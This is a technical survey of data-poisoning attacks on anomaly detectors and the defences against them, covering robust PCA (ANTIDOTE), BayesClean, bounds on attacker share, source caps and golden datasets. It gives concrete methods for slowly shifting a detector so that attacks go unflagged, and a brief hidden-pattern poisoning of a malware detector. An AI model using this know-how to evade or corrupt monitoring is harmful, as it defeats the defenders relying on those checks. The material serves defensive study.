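A detector that keeps learning usually centres its filter on its latest profile. Each round of poison shifts that centre, so the filter accepts slightly more extreme poison in the next round, as in the toy example with request lengths. The filter also starts to reject the legitimate points on the other side that would pull the centre back.

Take the earlier one-feature example, with normally distributed honest data centred on 0 and an alarm radius of 3σ, but suppose the defender uses a tighter filter for training and keeps only points within 2σ of the last centre. The attacker sends 20 percent of the incoming data and places it all at the filter's upper edge. The detector replaces its whole window in each round. In the first round, the filter keeps 95.45 percent of the honest points, which average 0, so the new centre is

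(0.2 × 2σ) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9545) = 0.42σ

The next two rounds follow in the same way, except that the accepted honest points no longer average zero:

| Round | Points accepted for training | Honest points rejected | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00σ to 2.00σ | 4.6% | 0.42σ |
| 2 | −1.58σ to 2.42σ | 6.4% | 0.59σ |
| 3 | −1.41σ to 2.59σ | 8.4% | 0.67σ |

The WebDAV exploit needs a shift of 0.54σ, which the attack reaches only in the second round. If the filter had stayed centred on zero, the centre would have remained at 0.42σ and the attack would never have succeeded.

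The tighter filter helps little unless it is fixed. A fixed 2σ filter raises the share the attacker needs from 18 to 26 percent. If the filter moves with the profile, the attacker needs about 16 percent, compared with about 15 percent when the detector trains on everything within its 3σ alarm radius.

With a 20 percent share, the centre eventually settles at 0.76σ, and the filter rejects 11 percent of honest points. With a large enough share it never settles. At any centre c, the poison pulls upwards with a force of ν × 2σ. The accepted honest points pull back with a force of (1 − ν)H(c), where H(c) is the average of c − x over honest points, counting rejected points as zero. This grows at first as the centre moves away, but peaks at about 0.69σ when c is near 1.5σ. Beyond that, the filter is rejecting so many honest points that their combined pull weakens. The centre runs away if

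ν × 2σ > (1 − ν) × 0.69σ, or ν > about 25.5 percent

With a 30 percent share of poison, the centre moves 1.16σ in three rounds, and the filter will reject a fifth of honest points in the next round. After 12 rounds, the centre has moved about 5σ, and the filter rejects more than 99 percent of honest points. With a 3σ filter, the centre drifts without limit once the share of poison reaches about 33 percent. The same threshold applies to the slab in the 256-feature example, although no share of poison could defeat that slab while it was fixed.

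A fixed filter discards more honest data when normal traffic changes. If the honest data shift by 1σ, a fixed 2σ filter discards 16 percent of them, and the mean of the rest moves only 0.72σ. The defender eventually has to re-centre the filter, preferably on data that somebody has checked. The next section describes a multi-week attack on network traffic that exploits this kind of gradual drift.

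### Stealthy poisoning and BayesClean

Recent work has found the same weakness in regression, where a model predicts a number, such as energy use, from other measurements. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack that balances damage against the risk of detection. The attacker maximises

α × (the model's prediction error) − (1 − α) × (the risk of detection)

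after scaling the two quantities so that neither dominates. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1 almost entirely about staying hidden. The risk depends on how the poison fits a model trained on clean data. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence is in use.

The tests of the attack used four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. The defences included TRIM, which repeatedly keeps the points with the smallest prediction errors and retrains on them, and SEVER, which looks for outliers in how each point would change the model. At α = 0.1, most of the defences made predictions worse than using no defence. In one constructed example, TRIM removed several honest points and none of the poison. This can happen because honest points can have larger errors than poisoned ones once the poison has pulled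 the model towards itself.

TRIM and several similar methods also need to know in advance how much of the data is poison, which a defender can rarely estimate. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean that does not. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a predicted value μ for each point and a standard deviation s for that prediction:

s² = (estimated noise in the data) + (uncertainty about the model)

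BayesClean rejects points that lie more than a set number of these standard deviations from the prediction. Poison that conflicts with the honest data increases the estimated noise, which widens the accepted band. This makes BayesClean less likely to discard honest points when there is a lot of poison. It needs no trusted data, but the defender must still choose the number of standard deviations.

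BayesClean outperformed most other defences when more than about 20 to 30 percent of the data was poisoned, including under stealthy attacks. With less poison and cruder attacks, it performed about as well as they did. It was less reliable for neural networks, sometimes making their predictions worse. DUTI, an older method that uses a small set of trusted data, also performed well except on house prices.

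The tests used an attack not designed against BayesClean. An attacker who knew about BayesClean could place poisoned points just inside its band, and the wider band would leave more room for them. An alarm radius that adjusts to poisoned data has the same problem, so a defender should test the widening band against such an attacker before using it in an anomaly detector.

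## Protecting a detector that learns correlations: the ANTIDOTE experiments

A centre and a radius don't capture how measurements vary together. In a large network, traffic rises by day and falls by night on nearly every link at once. A sudden flood on one route can break this pattern while leaving every link within its usual range. A detector can catch such a flood if it learns how the measurements normally vary together, but an attacker can then distort the learned pattern by poisoning the training data. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested such attacks on a well-known anomaly detector for network traffic and built a more robust version of it.

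### A profile made of directions

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed the original detector in 2004 for backbone networks, which carry traffic between distant sites. Operators can easily measure the total volume on each link, but not the volume on each route from one site to another. The detector therefore learns from a table of link volumes, with one row for every five minutes. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which has three steps:

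1. Subtract each link's mean volume, so that the data are centred on zero.
2. Find the direction v₁ along which the data vary most. This is the first principal component.
3. Find the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the components found so far, and repeat until there are K of them.

The spectral filter described earlier searches for the same direction as step 2, but it treats unusually high variance there as a sign of poison. PCA uses the directions of highest variance as the best description of normal traffic, so an attacker can change the profile by adding variance.

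To judge a new measurement x, the detector subtracts the centre c and removes everything the components can explain:

y = x − c

residual = y − (v₁ · y) v₁ − (v₂ · y) v₂ − … − (v_K · y) v_K

It raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a network has two links that always carry about the same volume, from 60 units at night to 140 by day. The only component is the direction in which both links rise equally. One night, when both links carry 70 units, a flood adds 30 to the second. The second link's new total of 100 is normal for that link, but the first is still at 70. The component accounts for the part of the flood that would raise both links by 15, leaving a residual of −15 on the first link and +15 on the second, with a length of about 21 units.

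The number of components, K, is hard to choose. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, applied the method to a week of data from Abilene, a research network linking American universities, and from its European counterpart Geant. They measured the variety of addresses and port numbers instead of traffic volume. Small changes in K could change the false positive rate by a factor of three or more. A short but drastic event on Geant went largely undetected because it had shifted the components towards itself, although nobody had intended this.

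### How extra traffic turns the components

The attacker in these experiments wants to launch a denial-of-service attack, overwhelming a target with traffic sent across the network, without raising an alarm. In the week before the attack, while the detector is collecting training data, the attacker sends extra traffic, which Rubinstein and colleagues call chaff, along the same route. The attacker controls one site where traffic enters the network, but cannot delay or remove other people's traffic or falsify the volumes that the network reports.

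The experiments measure the amount of chaff by the average increase in volume on the links along the attacked route. They don't measure it as a share ν of the data points, because chaff changes existing rows of the training table instead of adding new ones.

A simplified case shows how chaff works. Suppose the weakest component that the detector keeps has a standard deviation of 20 units. The direction of the attacked route lies at right angles to all the components, and normal traffic varies along it with a standard deviation of only 5. The attacker sends a burst of 65 extra units in one interval out of ten. The variance along the route becomes

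5² + 0.1 × 0.9 × 65² = 25 + 380 = 405

This is slightly more than the weakest component's variance of 20² = 400, so PCA drops that component and keeps the route's direction in its place. A later flood along the route leaves no residual, however large it is. The attacker added only 6.5 units of chaff per interval on average. Ordinary swings along the dropped component now enter the residual, which raises the alarm threshold if the detector calculates it from the training data.

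Routes in a real network usually overlap with several components, so the components turn gradually towards the attacked route.

The gap between the weakest component the detector keeps and the strongest one it leaves out determines how much an attacker has to do. Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, calculated the best attack on PCA for an attacker who can alter the entire data table. They describe each component by its singular value σ, which for centred data is its standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of rows. The attacker's budget η is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The attacker can turn a component through a full 90 degrees once

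η > (σ_K − σ_{K+1}) / √2

The best attack lowers the Kth value and raises the next one, each by half the gap between them, so that they meet. The combined change is √2 times half the gap, which gives the formula. In the simplified case, this is a root-mean-square change of 10.6 units per interval, compared with 20.6 for the bursts. An attacker who can only add independent chaff has to make a larger change because they cannot weaken the component they want to replace.

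Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, report that keeping more components does not help the defender. Each additional component has less variance than the last, so chaff can replace it more easily, and the larger set may also explain more of the flood.

### What each attacker knows

The experiments compare three attackers, who differ in what they know when they decide how much chaff to send.

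The uninformed attacker knows nothing about current traffic. In each five-minute interval, they choose at random whether to send a fixed amount of chaff or none.

The locally informed attacker can see the volume on the link where their traffic enters the network. They send chaff only when that volume is above a chosen level, usually the average:

chaff = (current volume − average volume)^θ

A larger exponent θ makes the attack stronger. Adding traffic when the route is already busy is effective because variance depends on squared deviations. If traffic along the route is already 10 units above average, one more unit raises the squared deviation from 100 to 121. The same unit sent when traffic is average raises it only from 0 to 1.

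The globally informed attacker knows the volume on every link, including future volumes, and can add chaff anywhere in the network. No real attacker could do this, but it gives an idea of how bad an attack could be. Finding the best plan was too difficult mathematically, so the group instead maximised the variance along the attacked route for a given total amount of chaff. The solution puts all the chaff on that route's links, so the attacker gains little from being able to reach other routes, at least under the simplified objective.

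### How ANTIDOTE replaces each estimate

ANTIDOTE keeps the overall design of the detector but changes how it estimates the centre, the components and the alarm threshold.

ANTIDOTE first replaces the mean with the spatial median (the geometric median described earlier). The median gave little protection in the example with 256 features, where a distance test had already kept all the poison inside the radius. Here no such test limits the bursts, so a single one could move the mean any distance. The centre matters mainly when the detector scores new traffic, because the search for components does not depend on it.

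ANTIDOTE then chooses components that maximise the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the variance. In the simplified case, the bursts raise the standard deviation along the route from 5 units to about 20, but they raise the MAD only to 5.7. This is far below the weakest component's MAD of 20, so ANTIDOTE still selects that component. Making the bursts larger would not raise the MAD further. An attacker using large bursts, far from normal traffic, would have to disturb about 45 percent of the intervals to raise the MAD to 20.

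PCA can calculate its components directly, but no efficient exact method exists for the MAD. ANTIDOTE uses PCA-GRID, an approximate search that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. To find the best direction between two perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, it tries a series of evenly spaced angles φ between −90 and 90 degrees:

w(φ) = cos(φ) w₁ + sin(φ) w₂

For each candidate, it projects the data onto that direction and computes the MAD of the results. With more than two links, the search goes through them one at a time:

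1. Start with the direction of the first link as the current best.
2. Search between the current best and each link's own direction in turn, and keep any candidate with a larger MAD.
3. Halve the range of angles and go through all the links again, for a fixed number of passes.
4. Store the resulting direction as a component, remove the variation along it from the data, and start again for the next component.

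The last change protects the alarm threshold. The original detector used a formula called the Q-statistic, which assumes that the residuals follow a normal distribution. On real traffic, large residuals were more common than this assumption allows. ANTIDOTE assumes a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and fits it to the squared lengths of the residuals using their median and MAD. For a desired false positive rate β below one half,

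threshold = median + 0.97 × MAD × ln(1 / (2β))

For a rate of 0.1 percent, this puts the threshold 6.0 MADs above the median, compared with 3.1 if the squared lengths were normally distributed. Assuming heavier tails reduces false alarms, while the median and MAD prevent a minority of extreme residuals from raising the threshold without limit. A radius that adjusts to poisoned data can help an attacker, as an earlier section showed, and using the MAD slows this but does not stop it.

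PCA-GRID needed the new threshold even without an attack. Both formulas gave reasonable thresholds for ordinary PCA, but with PCA-GRID the Q-statistic greatly underestimated the spread of the residuals and would have flagged too much normal traffic. One reason may be that directions chosen by the MAD can leave occasional large but legitimate swings unexplained.

### The test on the Abilene network

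The group tested both detectors on traffic recorded on Abilene between March and September 2004. The network had 12 sites and 144 routes, counting each site's route to itself. Each week contained 2,016 five-minute measurements. The 54 features were the volume in each direction on 15 links between sites and the volume entering and leaving at each site. Four components captured most of the variance.

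The main tests used two weeks in August, the first for training and the second for testing. The group picked these weeks because ordinary PCA missed the fewest floods in them, which favoured the original detector. For every level of chaff, they poisoned each route separately and then simulated a flood on it in every interval of the test week, making 290,304 floods per level. Each flood set the route's volume to 1.5 times a cutoff that Lakhina and colleagues had used to identify anomalies.

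The recorded traffic was unlabelled, so the false positive rate is less certain. The group smoothed each route's traffic over time and counted the intervals close to the smoothed curve as normal. This leaves out unusual but legitimate traffic, which is the most likely to cause false alarms.

Without poisoning, ordinary PCA missed 3.67 percent of the floods. Two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles were vulnerable from the start because their traffic already lay close to the principal components. Almost all the others were well protected. A unit of traffic on a route that crosses L links adds one unit to each of L measurements, so the combined change has length √L. The average route crosses 4.5 links, so a unit of flood traffic on it could add at most about 2.1 units to the residual. On 99 percent of routes, it typically added at least one unit.

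Chaff that raised the average volume on the attacked links by 10 percent had these effects on ordinary PCA:

| Attacker | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| Locally informed | 28% |
| Globally informed | 38% |

The uninformed attacker had the least success. The globally informed attacker could get more than 90 percent of floods through with about 30 percent extra traffic, but an increase that large would probably attract attention. The locally informed attacker needs access to only one link and, with 10 percent extra traffic, was nearly three quarters as successful as the globally informed attacker.

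Two other publications from the group give lower figures for the same kind of attack. In the 2008 abstract by Rubinstein and colleagues, the locally informed attack raises the share of missed floods from 4 to 24 percent, a sixfold increase. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* reports a sevenfold increase, while the figures in the table amount to a 7.6-fold increase. All three are for 10 percent extra traffic, and all support the conclusion that a modest amount of chaff defeats the detector.

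Moving the alarm threshold does not make the poisoned detector good at separating floods from normal traffic. The area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy across all possible thresholds, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. When the locally informed attacker added 20 percent extra traffic, ordinary PCA's score was already close to 0.5.

ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as ordinary PCA at each level of chaff. With a locally informed attacker adding 10 percent extra traffic, its miss rate would be about 14 percent, still nearly four times that of ordinary PCA on clean data. Its area under the curve was slightly lower than ordinary PCA's without chaff, but higher with 5 percent extra traffic, and the gap widened as chaff increased. Since this measure does not depend on the threshold, the advantage must come from the robust centre and components. ANTIDOTE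 also did better on most individual routes, and both detectors were close to perfect on the few where ordinary PCA was ahead.

The globally informed attack, the most effective against ordinary PCA, was the least effective against ANTIDOTE. The group had designed it to maximise variance, which ANTIDOTE does not use to choose components. The uninformed attack worked about as well against ANTIDOTE as against ordinary PCA. It shifts roughly half of all intervals by the same amount, so the normal half is hard to identify, and one half is also the breakdown point of the MAD.

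### Poisoning over several weeks

Operators of the original detector retrained it regularly, for example every week, because traffic patterns change. An attacker can exploit this by adding a little chaff at first and increasing the amount each week. The group called this a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog that does not notice its water slowly getting hotter.

The detector in these tests removed every interval it had flagged, then retrained on the rest. This filter judges new data by the last profile, so it has the weakness described in the previous section. Chaff that gets through one week shifts the profile and makes the next week's chaff harder to detect.

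The group could not run this test on the Abilene recordings because the traffic changed so much from one week to the next that ordinary PCA often performed poorly even without an attack. They simulated stable traffic instead. For each route, they fitted regular cycles lasting from 90 minutes to a week, then added random noise and occasional harmless surges. Stable traffic should make detection easier, so a successful attack here suggests that the detector would also fail in practice.

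They tried four rates of weekly growth in the average volume on the attacked links:

| Weekly growth | Floods missed by ordinary PCA | Floods missed by ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | rising slowly over many weeks | under 20% after ten weeks |
| 2% | over 50% after ten weeks | under 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | a peak after a few weeks, then a decline |
| 15% | over 70% after three weeks | a peak after a few weeks, then a decline |

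Ordinary PCA rejected only about 5 percent of the chaff at the three slower growth rates. At 15 percent growth, it rejected much more at first, but its rejection rate fell to the same level after about a month of poisoning.

In the single-week poisoning test, the attacker needed about 18 percent extra traffic to get half the floods through. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes the slow attack as using much less chaff in exchange for a moderately longer attack. The reduction is clear if an operator compares each week with the one before, since a 5 percent rise is easy to overlook. But three weekly rises of 5 percent compound to almost 16 percent, so an operator who compared current traffic with the level before the attack would see nearly as large an increase as in the single-week attack. This comparison is approximate because the two tests used different data.

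ANTIDOTE responded differently because chaff turned its components more slowly. At the two faster rates, the chaff grew faster than the profile adapted to it, so the detector flagged more of it each week and kept it out of the next training set. After a few weeks, it rejected most of the chaff, and the share of missed floods fell again. At the slower rates, it rejected a steady 9 or 10 percent of the chaff, about twice as much as ordinary PCA. The share of missed floods kept rising slowly, though it seemed to level off before the tests ended at about 20 weeks. A patient attacker therefore does better against ANTIDOTE by increasing the chaff 1 or 2 percent a week than by increasing it 15 percent.

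### Attacks designed against ANTIDOTE

The group did not test an attacker who optimises chaff against ANTIDOTE itself. The uninformed and locally informed attackers used general rules, and the globally informed attacker optimised against ordinary PCA. That attack's poor results against ANTIDOTE are therefore little guide to how well an equally knowledgeable attacker could do by targeting the MAD. The group left this question open but thought it unlikely that any attack could make a detector built on robust estimators completely useless. Li and colleagues do not answer it either, since they solved the attacker's problem only for ordinary PCA.

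The simplified case suggests where such an attacker might start. Suppose they send θ extra units in exactly half of the intervals. The traffic along the route then forms two equal groups, and the median lies midway between them. Nearly every point is about θ/2 from the median, so

MAD ≈ 1.4826 × θ/2 = 0.74θ

The MAD reaches the weakest component's 20 units when θ is 27, which requires an average of 13.5 units of chaff per interval. The bursts needed an average of 6.5 units against ordinary PCA and would never have worked against the MAD. The robust method therefore still makes the attacker send more chaff, but only about twice as much. If the attacker sends chaff in half of all intervals, ordinary PCA is harder to fool, because the standard deviation does not reach 20 units until θ is about 39.

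This calculation assumes normally distributed traffic and a route at right angles to the components, so the factor for a real network could be quite different. It also assumes that PCA-GRID finds the direction with the largest MAD. The search checks only a limited number of angles, and an attacker who knew which ones might find an easier way to mislead it.

Tests with untargeted contamination can mislead about which detector is safer. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* compares 11 detectors trained on records from a water treatment testbed. Its strongest tests mixed real attack records into the normal ones, in amounts up to 10 percent of the clean training data. Ordinary PCA had a clean F1 score of 0.813 and lost at most 0.045. A robust detector based on the minimum covariance determinant started at 0.726 and lost up to 0.126. Nobody had chosen the attack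 records to stretch the data along a particular direction, so the test leaves out the weakness that chaff on a single route exploits. Each detector's threshold was also reset using clean, labelled data after the contamination.

The ANTIDOTE experiments also covered only one size of flood and did not test realistic attackers who control several sites. The results on slow poisoning come entirely from simulated traffic with no long-term change. On a real network, legitimate growth of 1 or 2 percent a week could hide an attack that grows at the same rate, and a detector that rejected the growth would also reject legitimate traffic.

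## Limiting the attacker's share and stopping updates when false alarms rise

An attacker who sends all the new data can move a centroid detector's centre as far as they like. On most sites, though, honest users also send requests, which pull the centre back towards where it started. Kloft and Laskov proved that this pull limits how far the attacker can move the centre, however long the attack lasts.

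### Two opposing pulls

Under the average-out rule, each new point moves the centre by 1/n of the distance between them. Suppose the centre has already moved D radii towards the attack point. With probability ν, the next point comes from the attacker, who places it on the boundary and gains 1/n of a radius. With probability 1 − ν, it comes from an honest user. Honest points average to the original centre, which now lies D radii behind, so an honest point moves the centre back by D/n on average. The expected change is

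[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

This is positive while D is small and falls to zero when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

The expected displacement rises towards this value and never passes it. After i requests from both sides together, it is

expected D = ν/(1 − ν) × [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i]

The ratio ν/(1 − ν) is the number of attack requests per honest request. An attacker who sends 18 requests for every 100 honest ones can therefore expect to move the centre by at most 0.18 radii.

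The limit is the same for a detector that replaces its whole window at once. The attacker moves the centre by ν radii in the first round, then places the next batch at the new boundary, and the total approaches

ν + ν² + ν³ + … = ν / (1 − ν)

Whether the detector drops its oldest point or keeps all points affects how quickly the centre approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. The proof does not cover the nearest-out rule. Under that rule, a new honest point usually replaces another honest point, so it may barely pull the centre back.

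### The share an attacker needs

Solving for ν gives the share an attacker needs to produce a displacement D:

ν = D / (1 + D)

For the running example, this is 0.18/1.18, or about 15 percent. The following table shows how long the attack takes with a window of 1,000 requests:

| Attacker's share | Limit on expected displacement | Total requests to reach 0.18 | Attacker's own requests |
|---|---|---|---|
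| 10% | 0.11 | never | – |
| 15% | 0.176 | never | – |
| 16% | 0.19 | 3,450 | 550 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1,590 | 320 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 400 | 200 |
| 100% | none | 180 | 180 |

With a 16 percent share, the attack takes about five hours on the recorded site.

"Never" refers to the expected displacement, but a single attack can get further by luck. With a 14 percent share and a window of 1,000, the centre settles around 0.163 radii, but the random order of arrivals makes it vary by about 0.010 radii in either direction. An attacker who knows where the centre is can wait until it drifts past 0.18. With a window of 10,000, the typical variation is 0.003 radii. A defender with a small window should therefore keep the attacker's share well below the calculated figure. Kloft and Laskov proved that the variation disappears as the window grows. In their simulation with a window of 100,000 and a 5 percent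 share, the displacement closely followed the predicted curve for 500,000 steps.

### When the profile rejects honest data

The calculation so far assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. But once the profile has been displaced, the detector rejects the honest points that would pull it back the most, as with the moving filter described earlier. An attacker with a large enough share of the points can then move the profile without limit.

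Lost honest points also show up as false alarms, which a defender can measure. Kloft and Laskov propose a rule that stops updates when the false positive rate passes a limit α. In practice, it could work like this:

1. Hold new data back, for example for 24 hours.
2. Compute a candidate profile from the data.
3. Measure the share of honest requests that the candidate flags.
4. If the share is no higher than α, adopt the candidate. Otherwise, discard it, return to a saved profile and stop updating until somebody has investigated.

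The delay gives the defender enough requests to measure a small false alarm rate. A day's 14,500 requests produce about 15 false alarms at a rate of 0.1 percent and about 73 at 0.5 percent. With only 500 requests, those rates produce 0.5 and 2.5 false alarms on average. If the true rate stayed at 0.1 percent, a daily check on 500 fresh requests with a limit of 0.5 percent would still trip by chance about five times a year.

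### The bound with a false-alarm limit

If the rule keeps the false positive rate at or below α, rejected honest points can help the attacker in two ways. The detector loses up to a share α of the honest points that pull the centre back, which weakens their pull by at most αD. The remaining honest points may also lean towards the attack, by at most α radii on average. Balancing the two sides again gives

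ν = (1 − ν)(D − αD − α)

and the new limit is

D = [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For ν = 0.10 and α = 0.005, this is 0.1045/0.8955, or about 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 when the detector accepts all honest points. With α = 0.05, it is 0.170, almost enough for the attack in the running example. The proof assumes that honest points lie within one radius of the original centre and are spread evenly on both sides of it along the attack direction. It also assumes that the saved profile is clean.

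The rule is less sensitive to the attack itself. In the 256-feature version of the running example, a displacement of 0.18 raises the false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.47 percent, just below a limit of 0.5 percent. The closest exploit needs a displacement of only 0.058, which raises the rate to 0.12 percent. That adds about three false alarms a day on this site, too few to notice.

The rule protects against distant targets, even when the attacker sends all the new data. With α = 0.005, it stops updates at a displacement of about 0.18 radii with 256 features and 0.22 with one, so the attacker cannot shift the detector far enough to accept an exploit with a margin of 3. Lowering α to 0.002 stops updates at about 0.12 radii, which would also stop the attack in the running example. But Kloft and Laskov warn that too low a limit could shut down updates almost permanently.

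### Tests on recorded web traffic

To find out which attacks a cap on the attacker's share would stop, Kloft and Laskov calculated a critical share from the margin of each of their 20 classes of exploit, using ten random training sets. The last column here applies the bound with α = 0.005 to the same margins:

| Exploit | Margin (radii) | Critical share | Critical share with α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
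| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Barracuda Image | 0.073 | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Pajax | 0.107 | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| eDirectory | 0.153 | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Five of the 20 classes needed less than 10 percent of the traffic, and the other 15 needed between 13.2 and 15.2 percent. A defender who kept every attacker below 10 percent would therefore stop those 15. Stopping all 20 would require a cap of about 5 percent, or slightly less to allow for chance.

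The group then simulated attacks on the average-out detector to test the predictions. For the WebDAV exploit, theory predicted that the attacker would need to control 15.2 percent of the traffic, and the simulated attack failed with 14 percent and succeeded with 16. For ALT-N WebAdmin, the predicted share was 5.5 percent, and the attack failed with 4.5 percent and succeeded with 6.

The group ran a separate experiment to help choose α. They mixed poison aimed at the WebDAV exploit with honest requests and measured the false positive rate on 500 other honest requests. For each attacker's share, they took the highest rate over 10,000 steps and ten runs, and they chose α = 0.005 as a limit that would not disrupt normal operation. The honest requests were sampled repeatedly from a fixed pool, so the experiment contained no new applications or daily cycles that might also have raised the rate.

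Kloft and Laskov argue that generating so much traffic would be impractical on a highly visible site. It would be easy on the quiet site they recorded, but reaching the same share of traffic on a site that receives 10,000 legitimate requests a second would take about 1,800 requests a second.

### Capping each source

The bound helps only if something limits the attacker's share of the training data. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how groups of spammers tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The paper recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large fraction of the training data. A defender can limit the number of examples from each source or give each further example less weight.

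If the first request from a source counts fully, the second as one half, the third as one third, and so on, a hundred requests from one source count as only 5.2. But a hundred requests from a hundred sources still count as a hundred, so an attacker can get around the rule by posing as many users, a tactic known as a Sybil attack. If each source can fill at most 1 percent of the window, an attacker needs only 16 sources to exceed the critical share in the running example. Bursztein notes that such limits have driven a black market in accounts and internet addresses.

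A cap can even increase the attacker's share. Suppose a site receives 1,000 honest requests, of which 400 come from one company whose staff share an address. An attacker sends 100 more from ten addresses, or 9 percent of the traffic. If the detector keeps at most 50 requests per address, it discards 350 honest requests and none of the attacker's, so the attacker's share rises to 13 percent. The defender should calculate shares after applying the cap, and may need to give known shared addresses a higher allowance.

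Training only on requests from logged-in users makes it harder for an attacker to create new identities, especially if an account requires a payment or a verified employer. An attacker can still buy or steal accounts. A profile trained this way may also raise false alarms on anonymous visitors if they use the site differently.

### Quiet hours and bursts

A fixed allowance per source gives the attacker a larger share when honest traffic is low. Suppose the attacker can add one request a minute. During the day, when honest users send ten a minute, the attacker's share is 9 percent and the centre can be displaced by at most 0.10 radii. If honest traffic falls to one request a minute at night, the share rises to 50 percent and the limit to a full radius. The centre then moves 0.18 radii in about three hours and 20 minutes.

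An attacker can also hold back requests and send them in a burst. If 180 attack requests arrive with no legitimate ones between them, they complete the attack in the running example, although they make up only 1.2 percent of a day's traffic. The defender therefore has to limit the attacker's share within each window, not just over the day.

Holding data back also helps. If the detector fills its next window with a random sample of the whole day's requests, the same burst moves the centre by only about 0.012 radii. To move it 0.18 radii over several days, the attacker would have to send about 2,600 requests a day. Random sampling does not reduce the attacker's share of the day's traffic, so it protects against bursts but not against a steady flow. Because the detector waits for the day's requests, its profile can also be a day out of date.

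### How the stop rule can misfire

Legitimate change can also trigger the rule. If honest traffic shifts quickly, the profile lags behind and flags more honest requests. In the one-feature example, an honest shift of 0.22 radii is enough to trigger a limit of 0.5 percent. Returning to an older profile makes the problem worse, because it fits the new traffic even less well. Someone then has to decide whether the change is legitimate before updates can resume.

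An attacker may also want to stop the updates. If the defender treats every alarm as a false positive, the attacker can send strange but harmless requests that the detector is sure to flag. About 59 such requests a day, only 0.4 percent of the recorded site's traffic, would raise the apparent false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. The profile would then stay frozen while normal behaviour changed, until real false alarms became a problem. Measuring the rate on requests that somebody has already checked prevents this. An attacker with a large share could still trigger the rule by displacing the candidate profile.

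A detector that always saves its latest accepted profile may save one that an attacker has already shifted. If the detector also replaces its comparison data with recently accepted requests, the attacker can repeat a small shift many times, and each new profile will look normal compared with the previous one.

### Trusted reference data

The defender can test each updated model against a fixed set of checked data that the attacker cannot change. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of normal content and known attacks that a new classifier must handle correctly before release. For a centroid detector, the known attacks could include the 20 exploits. The defender rejects a candidate profile if it accepts any of them, however few false alarms it causes. This check cannot protect against a shift towards an exploit the defender has never seen.

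Comparing centres can also detect shifts towards exploits the defender doesn't know about. Suppose the defender in the example with 256 features has a trusted centre computed from 10,000 checked requests. Without an attack, sampling error will usually put the centre of a fresh window of 1,000 requests about 0.029 radii from the trusted one. A shift of 0.058 radii in any direction raises that distance to about 0.065. A defender who investigates anything above 0.05 would catch the shift towards the closest exploit, which barely showed in the false positive rate. However, the defender would also have to investigate legitimate changes of the same size. Bursztein suggests comparing each new classifier with the previous one, but comparing it with a fixed reference is safer against an attacker who moves the profile in small steps.

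GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development* reports that the US Air Force is creating such a reference, a "golden record" of training data, to reduce the risk of poisoning in large projects. *Securing AI Data Across The Lifecycle* describes how organisations can also sign datasets cryptographically when they collect them. A signature reveals later tampering with the data or a saved profile, but it does not help if the attacker's request was already in the data when it was signed.

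Reference data go out of date, and renewing them gives an attacker another chance to poison them. Someone has to inspect the new requests, because the current profile may accept poisoned ones.

### Telling poisoning from real change

*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners. According to CPO Magazine, the guidance advises that a gradual loss of accuracy suggests natural drift, while sharp spikes suggest poisoning. This distinction may help detect crude attacks, but in a boiling frog attack like those on ANTIDOTE, the profile moves as gradually as under natural drift. Honest traffic can also change abruptly, for example when a site launches a new application.

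An attacker can take advantage of such a launch, because an operator who expects extra false alarms that day may raise α or approve the update with little checking. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that poison can imitate a new pattern that seems worth learning, or arrive during a real change.

More sensitive statistical tests only partly solve the problem. A cumulative-sum test adds up small deviations over time, so it can detect a shift that no single observation shows. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) applied this test to data for a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The test compared each recorded step with a clean reference model's prediction. It detected aggressive poisoning but became less effective when the attacker kept the deviations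 small.

Detectors built to notice drift can themselves be attacked, as *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) described. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested this on systems that look for unfamiliar software. One of them, CADE, uses a neural network to turn each program into a point and measures that point's distance from the centres of the harmless and malicious classes. The attacker submitted harmless programs containing a hidden pattern, hoping that malware with the same pattern would later look both harmless and familiar.

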